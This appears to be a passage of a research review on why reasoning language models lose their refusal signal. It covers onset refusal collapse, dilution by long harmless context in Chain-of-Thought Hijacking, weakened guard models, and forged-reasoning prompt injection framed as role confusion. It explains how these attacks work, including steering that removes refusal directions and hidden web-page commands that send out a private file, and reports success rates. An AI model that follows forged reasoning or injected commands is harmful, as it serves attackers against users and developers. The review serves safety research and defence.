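*First Token Matters* (September 2026) places the loss at the start of the trace instead of the end. The researchers compared R1 7B, R1 8B and a 14-billion-parameter R1 model with ordinary chat models from the same families. While the models processed a harmful prompt, the refusal signal in the reasoning models partly followed the signal in the chat models. At the first generated token, the signal stayed strong in the chat models but dropped in the reasoning models, a drop the paper calls onset refusal collapse.

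The refusal directions for this comparison came from the chat models. The researchers first identified 200 attention heads that support refusal in a chat model, which is about a fifth of all the heads in the 8B model. They ablated these heads, recorded how the activations changed, and worked out how much of the change arose at each layer. That gave one direction *v* for each of the *L* layers. The refusal signal at a token is the average projection over all layers:

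*S* = (1/*L*) × Σ (*h* · *v*),

where *h* is the activation at each layer. Steering along these directions changed how often the R1 models complied, both upwards and downwards. In R1 8B, for example, the attack success rate went from 45% to 75% with the directions subtracted and to 21% with them added. The directions therefore do affect refusal in the reasoning models, even though they come from other models.

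The researchers measured the collapse as the increase in the gap between the two models' signals from the end of the prompt to the first generated token, divided by the average size of the four signals. Suppose the signals are 5 in the chat model and 4 in the reasoning model at the end of the prompt, then 5 and 1 at the first generated token. The gap grows by 3, from 1 to 4, and the average size of the signals is 3.75, so the result is 3 / 3.75 = 80%. Over 100 harmful prompts, the averages were 189% for R1 8B, 100% for the 14B model and 20% for R1 7B.

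The researchers then intervened at the start of the trace. In some tests they made the model begin with a short phrase about safety. In another they added the refusal directions at the first token only, with a strength that a small network set by predicting the gap to the chat model. Attack success rates on StrongREJECT fell in every case:

| Change at the start of the trace | R1 7B | R1 8B |
|---|---|---|
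| None | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| One word about safety | 20.1% | 4.5% |
| Eight-token sentence about safety | 24.6% | 10.5% |
| Refusal directions added | 15.0% | 7.4% |

The start of the trace is evidently a good place to intervene, which fits the earlier finding that a trace's opening sentence can determine the outcome. This doesn't show that the collapse there causes the harmful answers, because a word about safety can change everything the model writes afterwards and would probably help even if the signal normally disappeared much later.

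Some of the improvement came from the models refusing more in general. With the eight-token sentence, the error rate on an over-refusal test rose from 13.2% to 38.0% in R1 7B and from 5.2% to 22.4% in R1 8B.

Another analysis in the same paper supports the idea that the models don't simply miss the harmful part of the request. The researchers estimated how much each word of the prompt contributed to the model's choice between opening with "Okay" and opening with "Sorry". Harmful words ranked higher in the reasoning models than in the chat models. But instruction words such as "write" outweighed harmful words by more than 3 to 1 in the reasoning models, compared with about 2 to 1 in the chat models. The ratio was nearly as high when the reasoning model eventually refused (3.28) as when it complied (3.50), so it does little to predict whether the model will comply.

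### Why the two studies disagree

R1 7B and R1 8B appear in both studies, so the disagreement can't come from the choice of models. The signal could drop at both the start and the end of the trace, so the two accounts conflict over the middle. On the cliff account, the signal still points to refusal for most of the trace. On the onset account, it has already collapsed by the first token, and preventing the collapse keeps it higher for the rest of the trace.

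The two groups measured different quantities and called both of them refusal:

| | Refusal cliff | Onset refusal collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | probe | one direction per layer |
| Source | the reasoning model itself | a related chat model |
| Examples used | refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless chats | effects of ablating heads on harmful requests |
| Layers | the last | average over all |
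| Sharp drop | at the tokens that close the trace | at the first generated token |

The training data for the cliff probe can't separate harm from refusal. If the probe mainly detects harm during the trace, the plateau means the model is still writing about a harmful subject, not that it intends to refuse.

The score of a probe that detected only harm would not drop at the end, however, because the request is still harmful. The drop may instead come from how this probe was trained. All its training data came from the last layer at the last token before the answer, where the model is about to choose the answer's first word, and the refusals had to contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" near the beginning. At that position, the probe may largely detect whether the answer will open with an apology. In the middle of the trace, where the probe had no training examples and the next word belongs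 to the reasoning, the same weights may respond to the harmful subject instead. The score would then fall at the end even if the model had never intended to refuse.

The phrase list adds a smaller problem. Yang and colleagues found that such lists miss most of R1 8B's refusals, so the probe learned from a sample of refusals that overrepresents apologies. The missed refusals were not included among the non-refusals, because those all came from harmless chats.

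Yan and colleagues measured harm and refusal separately in Qwen3-4B. They computed one direction by comparing harmful with harmless requests, and another by comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. With thinking on, the first direction separated harmful from harmless requests throughout the trace, but refusals and compliances overlapped along the second. If the R1 models behave the same way, the plateau probably reflects harm recognition. This evidence is indirect, because it comes from another model and averages many trace tokens together, which could hide a refusal signal that appears in only a few.

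The directions behind onset refusal collapse have a different weakness. The method for finding the chat models' refusal heads compared the scores for "Sure" and "I", since chat models usually begin a refusal with "I'm sorry". The R1 models nearly always begin their traces with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse, so a drop at the first token may reflect a different way of starting a response. Averaging over layers could make this worse, because the deeper layers, where the model prepares to write "Okay", usually have larger activations and so contribute more to the average.

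The results on harmless prompts are unfavourable to the onset account. R1 8B, which had the clearest collapse on harmful prompts, also dropped noticeably on harmless ones, so its collapse seems the least specific to harm. R1 7B stayed fairly stable on harmless prompts but had only a small collapse on harmful ones. Information about the outcome can also be present at this position, since Ri and colleagues predicted refusal there in four other reasoning models.

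The plots of the scores may also hide part of the answer. Traces differ in length, so Yin and colleagues rescaled each one to run from 0 to 100. A one-token drop in a trace of several hundred tokens would be easy to miss on that scale.

### How to decide between them

Better measurements would resolve part of the disagreement. Researchers could sample many traces for each harmful request, keep the requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, and compute a separate refusal direction at each position. Since the same requests would appear among both the refusals and the answers, the direction could not reflect the harmfulness of the request. It could still reflect what the model had written so far, so researchers would need to restore the signal as well as find where it drops.

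An experiment that Yang and colleagues ran on R1 8B comes close, although it worked in reverse. They started with 100 harmful requests that the model refused, and steered it towards compliance:

| Trace | Steering | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | direction from the end of the request | 39% |
| Original | direction from the end of the trace | 43% |
| None | direction from the end of the request | 70% |
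| Rewritten under steering | direction from the end of the request | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | switched off for the answer | 48% |

When the original trace was kept, directions taken from either end of it had similar effects. Letting the model rewrite the trace made a large difference. The rewritten trace alone, without steering, reversed 48% of the refusals, so the text of the trace strongly influences whether this model refuses. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the cliff account, in which the decision is made entirely at the closing tokens.

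But the experiment can't establish the location, because the steering acted at all token positions, whichever end of the trace the direction came from. The researchers also did not report how often the model complied with no trace and no steering, so some of the 70% may be due to removing the trace.

A decisive version would begin with runs in which the model complied, and restore the refusal signal at one position only. It would raise the signal no higher than its level in runs where the model refused the same request. The two accounts predict opposite results:

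| Where the signal is restored | Trace | If the loss happens at the start | If the loss happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the trace | rewritten from there | refusals return | the model still complies |
| Tokens that close the trace | original | the model still complies | refusals return |

If refusals returned in both cases, the signal could be lost at either point, and restoring it at one would be enough. Applying the same restoration to harmless requests would show whether it brings back a judgement about harm or just makes the model refuse more often.

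The interventions in *First Token Matters* roughly correspond to the first row, and refusals did return. But the strength of the interventions was set by comparison with a chat model that refuses much more readily, so they may have pushed the signal higher than it ever goes in the R1 models. The closest evidence on the second row is the ablation of suppression heads, which probably affected the whole trace. The results therefore only weakly favour a loss that begins early and continues through the text of the trace, because the test at the closing tokens is still missing.

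## How long harmless context weakens the refusal signal

Reasoning models can lose their refusal signal on plain harmful requests, and adversarial context can make the loss worse. One simple kind is a long stretch of harmless reasoning placed before the request. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, first posted in October 2025, Zhao and colleagues (a different team from the one that separated harmfulness from refusal) attribute its effect to dilution, the weakening of a safety signal as harmless text makes up more of what the model reads. Their argument has four premises:

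1. Signal: refusal depends on an internal signal that researchers can measure.
2. Length: the signal falls as the harmless reasoning grows.
3. Attention: the model's attention to the harmful words falls too.
4. Heads: the attention heads that turn away from the harmful words help to produce the signal.

If all four hold, harmless reasoning draws attention away from the request, the refusal signal fades and the model complies.

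### The signal at different lengths

The evidence for the signal itself is good in Qwen3-14B. As described earlier, removing one direction switched most refusals off, and adding it switched most on.

To test the effect of length, Zhao and colleagues gave this model prompts containing a harmless task and a request. The model wrote up to 47,000 tokens of reasoning about the task. They then cut tokens from the middle to make five shorter versions, the shortest with 1,000 tokens, and measured the projection onto the refusal direction at the last token of each. They used harmless requests, plain harmful requests, and the same harmful requests inside a well-known jailbreak template.

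The signal was close to zero in the early layers and became distinct after about layer 15 of 40. As the reasoning grew longer, the signal fell for both kinds of harmful request, mostly in the late layers, but hardly changed for harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same trend less clearly, but memory limits restricted that test to 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

Cutting from the middle was sensible because every version ends with the same words, so a different ending can't explain the fall in the refusal signal. A general drift in the activations is also unlikely, because the readings for harmless requests stayed stable. However, only the longest version is intact. The others jump from the start of the reasoning to its end, and that gap could also affect the activations.

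A bigger problem is that the measured text ends before the model gets to the request. In these runs, the model reasons about the harmless task first, so a weak refusal signal may only mean that it is still working on that task. The signal could recover once the model turns to the request.

The researchers also did not report how often the model refused at each length. They compared the signal in successful and failed attacks, but they measured it at the last token of the whole response, after the model had already refused or given a harmful answer. So the signal falls with length, but it is unclear how much this reduces refusals.

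### Crowding and reallocation

A model's attention to harmful words can fall in two ways, and "dilution" could refer to either. An attention head gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

weight = *e*^score / (sum of *e*^score over all tokens).

Suppose 20 harmful tokens each score 3 and *N* other tokens each score 0. Since *e*³ is about 20.1 and *e*⁰ is 1, the harmful tokens receive this share of the head's attention:

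share = (20 × 20.1) / (20 × 20.1 + *N*).

With 1,000 other tokens, the harmful tokens receive 29% of the head's attention, and with 10,000 they receive 4%. This drop is due to crowding, in which the scores don't change but the same total attention is spread over more tokens. In reallocation, the scores themselves change. If the harmful tokens' score drops from 3 to 2 with 1,000 other tokens, their share falls from 29% to 13%.

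Crowding leaves the head's preference intact, so strengthening that preference could compensate for the extra text. Reallocation may leave little preference to strengthen, so it would need a different remedy.

Zhao and colleagues describe crowding when they explain their results, since they say that harmful tokens make up only a small fraction of the context. But their main attention measurement can't detect it. For each head, they divided the attention on the harmful words by the attention on the words of the harmless task in the same prompt. Both stretches of text have a fixed length, and softmax divides the weights in both by the same total, which cancels out of the ratio. In the example, suppose that 400 of the other tokens are the words of the harmless task:

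| Case | Other tokens | Score of harmful tokens | Share of attention | Ratio to harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 3 | 29% | 1.0 |
| Crowding | 10,000 | 3 | 4% | 1.0 |
| Reallocation | 1,000 | 2 | 13% | 0.37 |
| Both | 10,000 | 2 | 1.5% | 0.37 |

The measured ratio fell from 0.190 at 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 at 4,000, a drop of 17%. This drop must reflect a reallocation of attention between harmful and harmless words. The shift is modest, equivalent to lowering the score of the harmful words by about 0.18 relative to the harmless ones. The measurements stop at 4,000 tokens, but the refusal signal kept falling up to 47,000, so the attention data cover less than a tenth of the range they are supposed to explain.

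Crowding very probably happens as well, because of how softmax works. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that a few tokens can keep a fixed share of attention only if their lead in score grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. In the example, keeping the share at 29% with 10,000 other tokens would require a score of 5.3 instead of 3.

Crowding can also greatly weaken a relevant signal in tasks unrelated to safety. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to pick out the one relevant document in a collection. At one layer, that document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. Individual attention heads still ranked the right document first more often than the model named it, so some of the information survived, but this ranking also got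 worse. With about a million tokens of documents, the model found the right one 0.2% of the time on one test set. When the researchers scaled up the attention scores according to the size of the collection and limited how many documents the model attended to, accuracy rose to 20.0%, about the same as a conventional search model.

The adversarial suffix that Arditi and colleagues tested in 2024 is a clearer case of reallocated attention, because it weakened the refusal direction while a random string of the same length did not. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that attention to the unsafe part of a request falls during a range of attacks. Two existing defences worked better the more they restored that attention.

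### What the head ablation tested

For the last premise, Zhao and colleagues looked in layers 15 to 35 for heads whose attention ratio fell as the reasoning got longer, and selected the 60 with the strongest trend. In their plots, ablating 6 selected heads lowered the refusal signal more than ablating 6 random ones. Selected heads in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than deeper ones.

The heads therefore help produce the signal, at least more than random heads do. The experiment can't establish the researchers' further conclusion that the attack works by undermining these heads, because they measured only the signal and did not count refusals. Also, ablation removes everything a head contributes, whereas longer reasoning lowered the average attention ratio by only 17%.

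The choice of heads is another weakness. A head that attends only weakly to the request has little attention to lose, so the selection probably favoured heads that attend to it strongly. Removing those heads would probably weaken the signal whether or not their attention falls with length. A fairer control would be to remove heads that attend to the harmful words just as strongly but keep doing so as the text grows.

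Success rates for the full attack don't isolate the effect of length, because the attack also disguises the request. The model may comply mainly because of the disguise. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to keep the request the same and change only the text around it.

### A controlled test on guard models

In August 2026, Chen, Wu and Hu ran this kind of test in *LongGuard* on guard models, which judge text but don't answer requests, so their experiments measure harm recognition, not refusal. They compared 15 guards, counting strict and lenient settings of the same model separately.

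In the main test, they put an unsafe text among harmless passages from Wikipedia, for a total of 256 to 32,768 words. In the control, they filled the same length with copies of the unsafe text. The input gets longer in both tests, but only in the main test does harmless text take up more and more of it. The table gives the average share of unsafe inputs that the guards flagged:

| Input | 256 words | 32,768 words | Change in points |
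|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe text among harmless passages | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 |
| Unsafe text repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 |

On these figures, length alone accounts for about a third of the loss, and the harmless text for the rest. The effect of length could be larger, because the repeated text gives a guard many more chances to detect the harm. The guards still identified safe inputs almost as often as before (an average drop of 1.3 points), so they did not simply become erratic.

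The decline varied widely between guards. As the context grew longer, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B went from flagging 84% of unsafe inputs to 69%, while WildGuard-7B went from 86% to almost none. At the greatest length, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs contained no readable verdict, so part of its decline was not a failure to recognize harm.

Crowding can't fully explain this either. In prompts of the same length, guards detected an unsafe text more often at the beginning or end than in the middle, by as much as 31 points at 16,000 words. They also did slightly better when the harmless passages were on a related topic. If only crowding mattered, related passages should make detection worse by drawing more attention away from the unsafe text.

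Chen and colleagues then measured attention in six of the guards, from the last token before the verdict. Attention to the unsafe text on the longest inputs was between a fifth and a third of its level on the shortest. With repeated copies, it rose. The guards' preference for the verdict "unsafe" over "safe" shrank in the main test but did not shrink consistently in the control. Attention, preference and detection were still correlated after they controlled for length, though all 48 data points come from the same six models.

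The strongest evidence comes from two interventions on inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 words, where the six guards originally flagged 47.8% of the unsafe inputs. When the researchers restricted the guards to the unsafe text and the template, the figure rose to 70.2%. When they restricted them to an equal amount of harmless text instead, it fell to 24.0%. The improvement therefore depended on keeping the unsafe text, not just on shortening the input. The 24.0% is surprisingly high for text with nothing unsafe in it. Those flags may be false alarms, in which case some of the original 47.8% probably are too.

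For the second intervention, the researchers picked the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured the unsafe text over the filler. They multiplied these heads' attention to the unsafe text and rescaled the weights so that they still summed to one:

| Attention multiplied by | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.5 points | no gain |
| 4 | +3.8 points | no gain |
| 8 | +6.4 points | no gain |

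This intervention restores attention without changing the length or wording of the input, and detection improves as attention increases. Lost attention is therefore part of the cause. But it may be a fairly small part, or these heads may account for only some of the lost attention, because even the largest increase recovered just over a quarter of what the guards gained when they saw the unsafe text alone.

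Multiplying attention this way requires knowing in advance which text is unsafe. A practical version divides all the scores in the selected heads by a number below one, which widens the gaps between them. In the earlier example, dividing by 0.5 turns a score of 3 into 6 and leaves 0 unchanged, so with 10,000 other tokens the harmful tokens' share of attention rises from 4% to 45%. This can only work if the head still scores the harmful tokens higher than the others, so it is a remedy for crowding. On the main test set, dividing the scores raised F1, a combined measure of missed harm and false alarms, from 65 to 76 out of 100. Splitting the input into short pieces and checking each one raised F1 to 82, but it also raised the share of safe inputs that the guards wrongly flagged from 17% to 29%.

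The results may apply to other models, because most of these heads already existed in the general models that developers turned into guards. But a guard only classifies text, so the experiments don't test whether restoring attention would bring back refusals in a model that reasons and then answers.

### Long contexts and refusals

Tests that add plain filler to a request show no general decline in refusals. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length tested.

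Neither change is easy to interpret as a change in safety. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks dropped to zero at 200,000 tokens, so the model had largely stopped working. GPT-4.1-nano also got much worse at harmless tasks, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of its new refusals.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, from February 2026, covers 15 models and uses text from novels as filler. When the context stated the harmful request outright, the average share of safe responses fell from 100% with no filler to 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. This suggests that filler alone does not stop most of these models from responding safely, though Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%.

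A response counted as safe unless it fully carried out the harmful request, so some of these models may have missed the request rather than refused it. GPT-OSS-20B gave safe responses 99% of the time at 64,000 tokens, but in a matching test with harmless requests, it found and acted on only 75% of them.

Length mattered more when the model had to infer the harmful request from pieces of the context. The average share of safe responses fell from 55% without filler to 42% at 64,000 tokens, and for GPT-OSS-20B it fell from 89% to 48%. To test whether the model could still put the pieces together, the researchers gave it harmless requests in the same form. It reconstructed 95% to 100% of them at every length, so it probably understood most of the harmful ones too but failed to judge them as harmful.

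Dilution could explain why context length affects models' handling of stated and inferred harm so differently. If a model recognises inferred harm only faintly, losing a little of that signal might be enough to make it comply, whereas with a clearly stated request it might lose more and still refuse. But the study didn't measure the models' internals, and the pattern is not universal. For the hardest kind of inference, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking became safer with length, going from 29% to 64%.

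### Whether longer reasoning helps or hurts

Outside filler lengthens a reasoning model's context, and so does the model's own thinking. Developers initially had reason to expect longer reasoning to help against attacks. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini with different amounts of reasoning. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with misleading instructions in the prompt, attacks often stopped working almost entirely as the models reasoned more. People trying to break o1-preview by hand needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest.

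Even then, more reasoning had mixed results for harmful requests. It helped against a fixed collection of known jailbreaks but made little difference when an automated attacker could keep rewording the request. The researchers attributed this to the grading, because many of the reworded requests no longer clearly violated OpenAI's policy.

They also noticed that attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, at every setting except the lowest. The models seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops. This looks like an early sign of the problem that Zhao and colleagues later described, but difficult cases may also cause both long reasoning and mistakes.

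Later studies of open models report conflicting effects of reasoning length on compliance with harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that s1-32B's compliance rose from 27% with almost no reasoning to 51% with its normal reasoning, and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* capped the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models at various lengths up to 1,024 tokens. On StrongREJECT, the models complied less as the cap got tighter, and least with reasoning switched off.

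But Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that reasoning length had almost no effect on refusals in open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1 models. They set budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens by cutting the reasoning off or prompting the model to continue. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of harmful requests across this range. Longer reasoning did help these models ignore instructions hidden in a document when the prompt explicitly told them to ignore such instructions.

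Dilution by harmless text poorly explains the s1-32B result, the steepest of these. The test involved no harmless task, so the extra reasoning was presumably about the harmful request itself. The reasoning of a closely related model, s1.1-7B, often includes invented innocent motives for the user, and a longer trace leaves more room for them. The longest condition also changed the prompt, so its effect may not come from length alone. More compliance also doesn't necessarily mean worse judgement, since Ri and colleagues found that thinking can make models answer harmless requests more often too.

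Under the attack with long harmless reasoning, GPT-5-mini complied with 72% of harmful requests at minimal reasoning effort, 76% at low and 68% at high. Each setting was tested on 50 requests, so the rates differ by only two to four requests, which could easily be due to chance. The effort setting also may not closely control the length of the reasoning.

The clearest evidence that more reasoning can help comes from the study of inferred harm. Although that study covers 15 models, it varied reasoning effort only in GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B. At 64,000 tokens of context, GPT-OSS-120B's safe responses rose from 12% at low effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. For GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers also sorted the unsafe responses at 16,000 tokens by what went wrong in the trace:

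| Effort | Average trace length | Safe | Missed the harm | Complied with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 73% | 20% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 22% | 18% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13% | 10% |

Most of the improvement came from the model recognising harm it had previously missed. This makes sense for inferred requests, because the model has to work out what is being asked before it can judge the request, and there is much less to work out when a request is plainly worded.

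These results conflict less with the dilution experiments than they seem to. Even at high effort, the average trace was only about 1,000 tokens long, the shortest length measured in Qwen3-14B. GPT-OSS-20B was also reasoning about the request, while Qwen3-14B was reasoning about something unrelated.

The proportion of the trace that deals with safety may therefore matter more than the trace's length. *RAPO* (2026) counted safety-related sentences in reasoning traces and found that they made up a larger share when the model refused, and a smaller share as attacks became more complex. This is only a correlation, and a trace that ends in refusal will naturally contain more sentences about safety.

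Safety training may be another reason for the mixed results. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust. GPT-OSS, which had explicit safety training, improved with more reasoning effort, while s1-32B, which learned to reason from data without safety training, got worse. This would explain why some models gain little from longer reasoning, but not why others become more harmful. To find out whether length or content is responsible, researchers could give the same model traces of equal length, some about the request and some about an unrelated task, and count how often it refuses.

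## How forged reasoning is taken for the model's own

Long harmless context seems to weaken the refusal signal. Another kind of adversarial context is invented reasoning, written in the style of the model's own trace, that falsely concludes the request should be approved. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that this works because the model mistakes the text for a conclusion it has already reached, an error they call role confusion.

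### Roles and their authority

A model receives a whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. Tags in the chat template divide the sequence into roles, and each role has a different authority:

| Role | Contents | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| System | the developer's standing instructions | follow, even against the user's wishes |
| User | the user's messages | follow, within the developer's limits |
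| Tool | web pages, files and other outside data | use as information, never obey |
| Reasoning | the reasoning trace | trust, and act on its conclusions |
| Assistant | the model's earlier answers | continue from them |

The software adds these tags and normally breaks up any that a user types, so they are a secure way to tell the roles apart, unlike wording, which anyone can imitate.

A model treats text in the reasoning role as authoritative because a trace would save no work if the model had to re-examine every conclusion before using it. Deliberative alignment relies on this trust. If forged text gains the same authority, it replaces the model's own decision in the safety reasoning pathway. The link from decision to answer still works, so the model acts on the forged decision.

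### The role probe

To measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text, Ye and colleagues needed a probe that responds to tags. Ordinary conversations would be poor training data because text in user tags also tends to sound like a user, so a probe could learn to detect the writing style instead of the tags.

They therefore took 250 passages of web text and wrapped each one in the tags of all five roles. Since every role contained the same words, only the effect of the tags could tell the roles apart. They also added filler so that a passage's position would not give its role away. They then trained a linear probe to read the role from the activation *h* of each token inside the tags:

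P(role) = *e*^(*w* · *h* + *b*) / (sum of the same expression over all roles).

Each role has its own weights *w* and offset *b*. The probabilities add up to one, so the probe divides all the probability among the roles even when none of them fits. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness". For simplicity, we call it the reasoning score, and we call the probability of the user role the user score.

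They first applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes, in which GPT-OSS-20B had written two short traces. They changed only the tags:

| Tags | Average reasoning score of the trace text |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| User tags around the whole conversation | 85% |

In the last case, the user score of the trace text was only 2%. The probe had learned only from tags, but even without them, the style of the reasoning affected the activations in much the same way as the reasoning tag.

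That result comes from one conversation and one model. A larger test covered 200 conversations in GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B, but it measured user and assistant text, not reasoning. Text written by users had a user score of 84% to 100% in user tags and 76% to 88% in tool tags, so changing the tag lowered the score by only 3 to 12 percentage points. In a later essay, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), the researchers add that a linear probe can cleanly separate the reasoning role in fewer models than the user and assistant roles, and that GPT-OSS-20B is an especially good case. Most of the evidence about how models represent forged reasoning internally comes from GPT-OSS-20B.

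### What the reasoning score measures

The probe's reasoning score may reflect how strongly the model expects more reasoning to follow, rather than whether it takes the text as its own. Activations help predict the next token, and both a reasoning tag and a reasoning style make further reasoning more likely. A score of 85% therefore doesn't mean that the model is 85% sure it wrote the text.

In another experiment with the same probes, Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt about 100 tokens in. The untagged text at the start scored close to 100% as system text, while the real system prompt scored about 5%. They conclude that GPT-OSS-20B identifies system text by its position. But it would be odd for a model to treat the first lines of a shuffled chat as its developer's instructions, so the score may not measure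 authority at all.

A model's activations may also contain information about roles that this probe misses. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) presented the same command either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarize. Their probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of about 0.92 in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even when quotation marks suggested the wrong answer. This is evidence against the broad claim that models have no internal boundary between instructions and data, but it doesn't show that models track tags, because both versions were user messages.

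### Absurd reasons and plain wording

Ye and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. Without forged reasoning, these models complied with 0% to 4% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. With it, they complied with about 60% on average. GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2 complied with 74% to 92%.

Two controls tested why the forged text works. One kept the style but replaced the justification with an absurd one that made permission depend on something irrelevant, such as the time of day. The other kept the argument but had a language model reword it in ordinary prose.

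| Comparison | Original version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible or absurd justification | 63% | 60% |
| Reasoning style or ordinary prose | 61% | 10% |

In GPT-OSS-20B, rewording the forged text also cut its average reasoning score from 79% to 29% and raised its user score to 63%. The model's genuine reasoning scored 68%, less than the forgeries did before rewording. Ye and colleagues suggest that the forgeries exaggerate the features of the model's style.

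They conclude that the model does not scrutinize what it takes for its own thought. The argument needs three premises:

1. Misattribution: the model takes the forged text for its own reasoning.
2. Trust: the model acts on its own reasoning without checking it.
3. Cause: the misattribution is what makes the model comply.

The probe and the rewording support the first premise. The absurd justifications support the second, because if the model had scrutinized them, they should have succeeded less often than plausible ones. At the least, their success makes it unlikely that the forgeries work by persuasion.

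However, Ye and colleagues give no result for absurd justifications in ordinary prose. If a model scrutinizes only text that it attributes to others, absurd reasons should do worse than plausible ones without the reasoning style. If they did equally well, the model might largely ignore reasons, whatever their source. The test would need a setting with a success rate above 10%, because at 10% absurd reasons have little room to do worse.

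### Whether rewording changes more than style

Rewriting a whole paragraph can easily change more than its style. The new version may state the conclusion less firmly, sound less like official policy, or leave out a repetition that mattered. The rewriting model had instructions to preserve the content but may not have done so.

A finer version of the test partly answers this objection. Ye and colleagues changed one feature of the forged text at a time and measured GPT-OSS-20B again:

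| What they changed | Reasoning score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| One characteristic phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Five characteristic phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| Full rewording | 20% | 10% |

Replacing a single two-word phrase lowered the success rate by 19 points, though such a small change can hardly weaken an argument. Style therefore matters independently of content, even if part of the effect of full rewording comes from changes in content. The differences between the rows are more reliable than the success rates themselves, since the paper's main results put this model's rate above 80%, not at 61%.

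Style could matter even if the model doesn't mistake the forged reasoning for its own, though. The model may just be continuing the kind of text it has read, and so carry the false conclusion into its actual trace. In a published example, the real trace adopts the forged justification before the model answers. Absurd reasons would be as easy to continue as plausible ones, and ordinary prose would be a weaker cue, which fits the results of both controls. This explanation also predicts high reasoning scores if the probe detects what kind of text is likely to follow.

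### How far models trust their own traces

Research on altered traces gives the trust premise some support. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered the traces of GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking on science, general knowledge and mathematics problems. They warned the models that a trace might have been changed and asked whether it had. The models usually did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, even when the second half of the trace was missing or another model had written all of it. In early tests without the warning, they did no better than chance.

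So a model could easily miss a false conclusion once it is in the trace. But the models were no better at spotting changes to their own traces than changes to other models' traces, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a model recognizes its own reasoning by style. The two results are compatible if models respond to a style that most reasoning traces share, or if their activations contain information about authorship that the models can't report.

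Models also seem to judge text more leniently when they take it for their own, though they still scrutinise it to some extent. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated their own earlier output more favourably than identical output attributed to another model, including when rating how harmful a story was. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored text higher when a label named them as its author than when it named another model.

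Still, models don't always follow their reasoning traces. The distilled Qwen3-8B that Zhou and colleagues tested usually stayed safe after a forced compliant opening, and s1.1-7B with some safety training sometimes gave a safe answer after reasoning that justified complying. In both cases the text was in the real reasoning role, with the correct tags. The evidence therefore fits reduced scrutiny of the trace better than no scrutiny.

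### Prediction and cause

Ye and colleagues also used the probe to predict which attacks would succeed. They pooled 626 attempts on GPT-OSS-20B, half with the original forgeries and half with the reworded ones, and sorted them into groups by reasoning score. The success rate rose from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest. The probe computed each score before the model wrote anything.

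This pattern could appear even if the score had no influence on the answer. Suppose every original forgery had a high score and a 90% chance of success, and every reworded one had a low score and a 9% chance. The success rate would rise with the score from 9% to 90%, although the score only indicated which version the model had read. The score would add information only if it also predicted success among forgeries in the same style.

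The agent tests deal with this problem better, though they involve false user commands rather than forged reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B had to summarize a web page containing a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. The command stayed the same, but 212 framings changed how it appeared to the model. Some attributed the command to the user and others to a tool. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack's success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest.

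The score also predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role that the framing declared. For framings that named the user, the fitted equation is

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 0.84 + 6.01 × user score.

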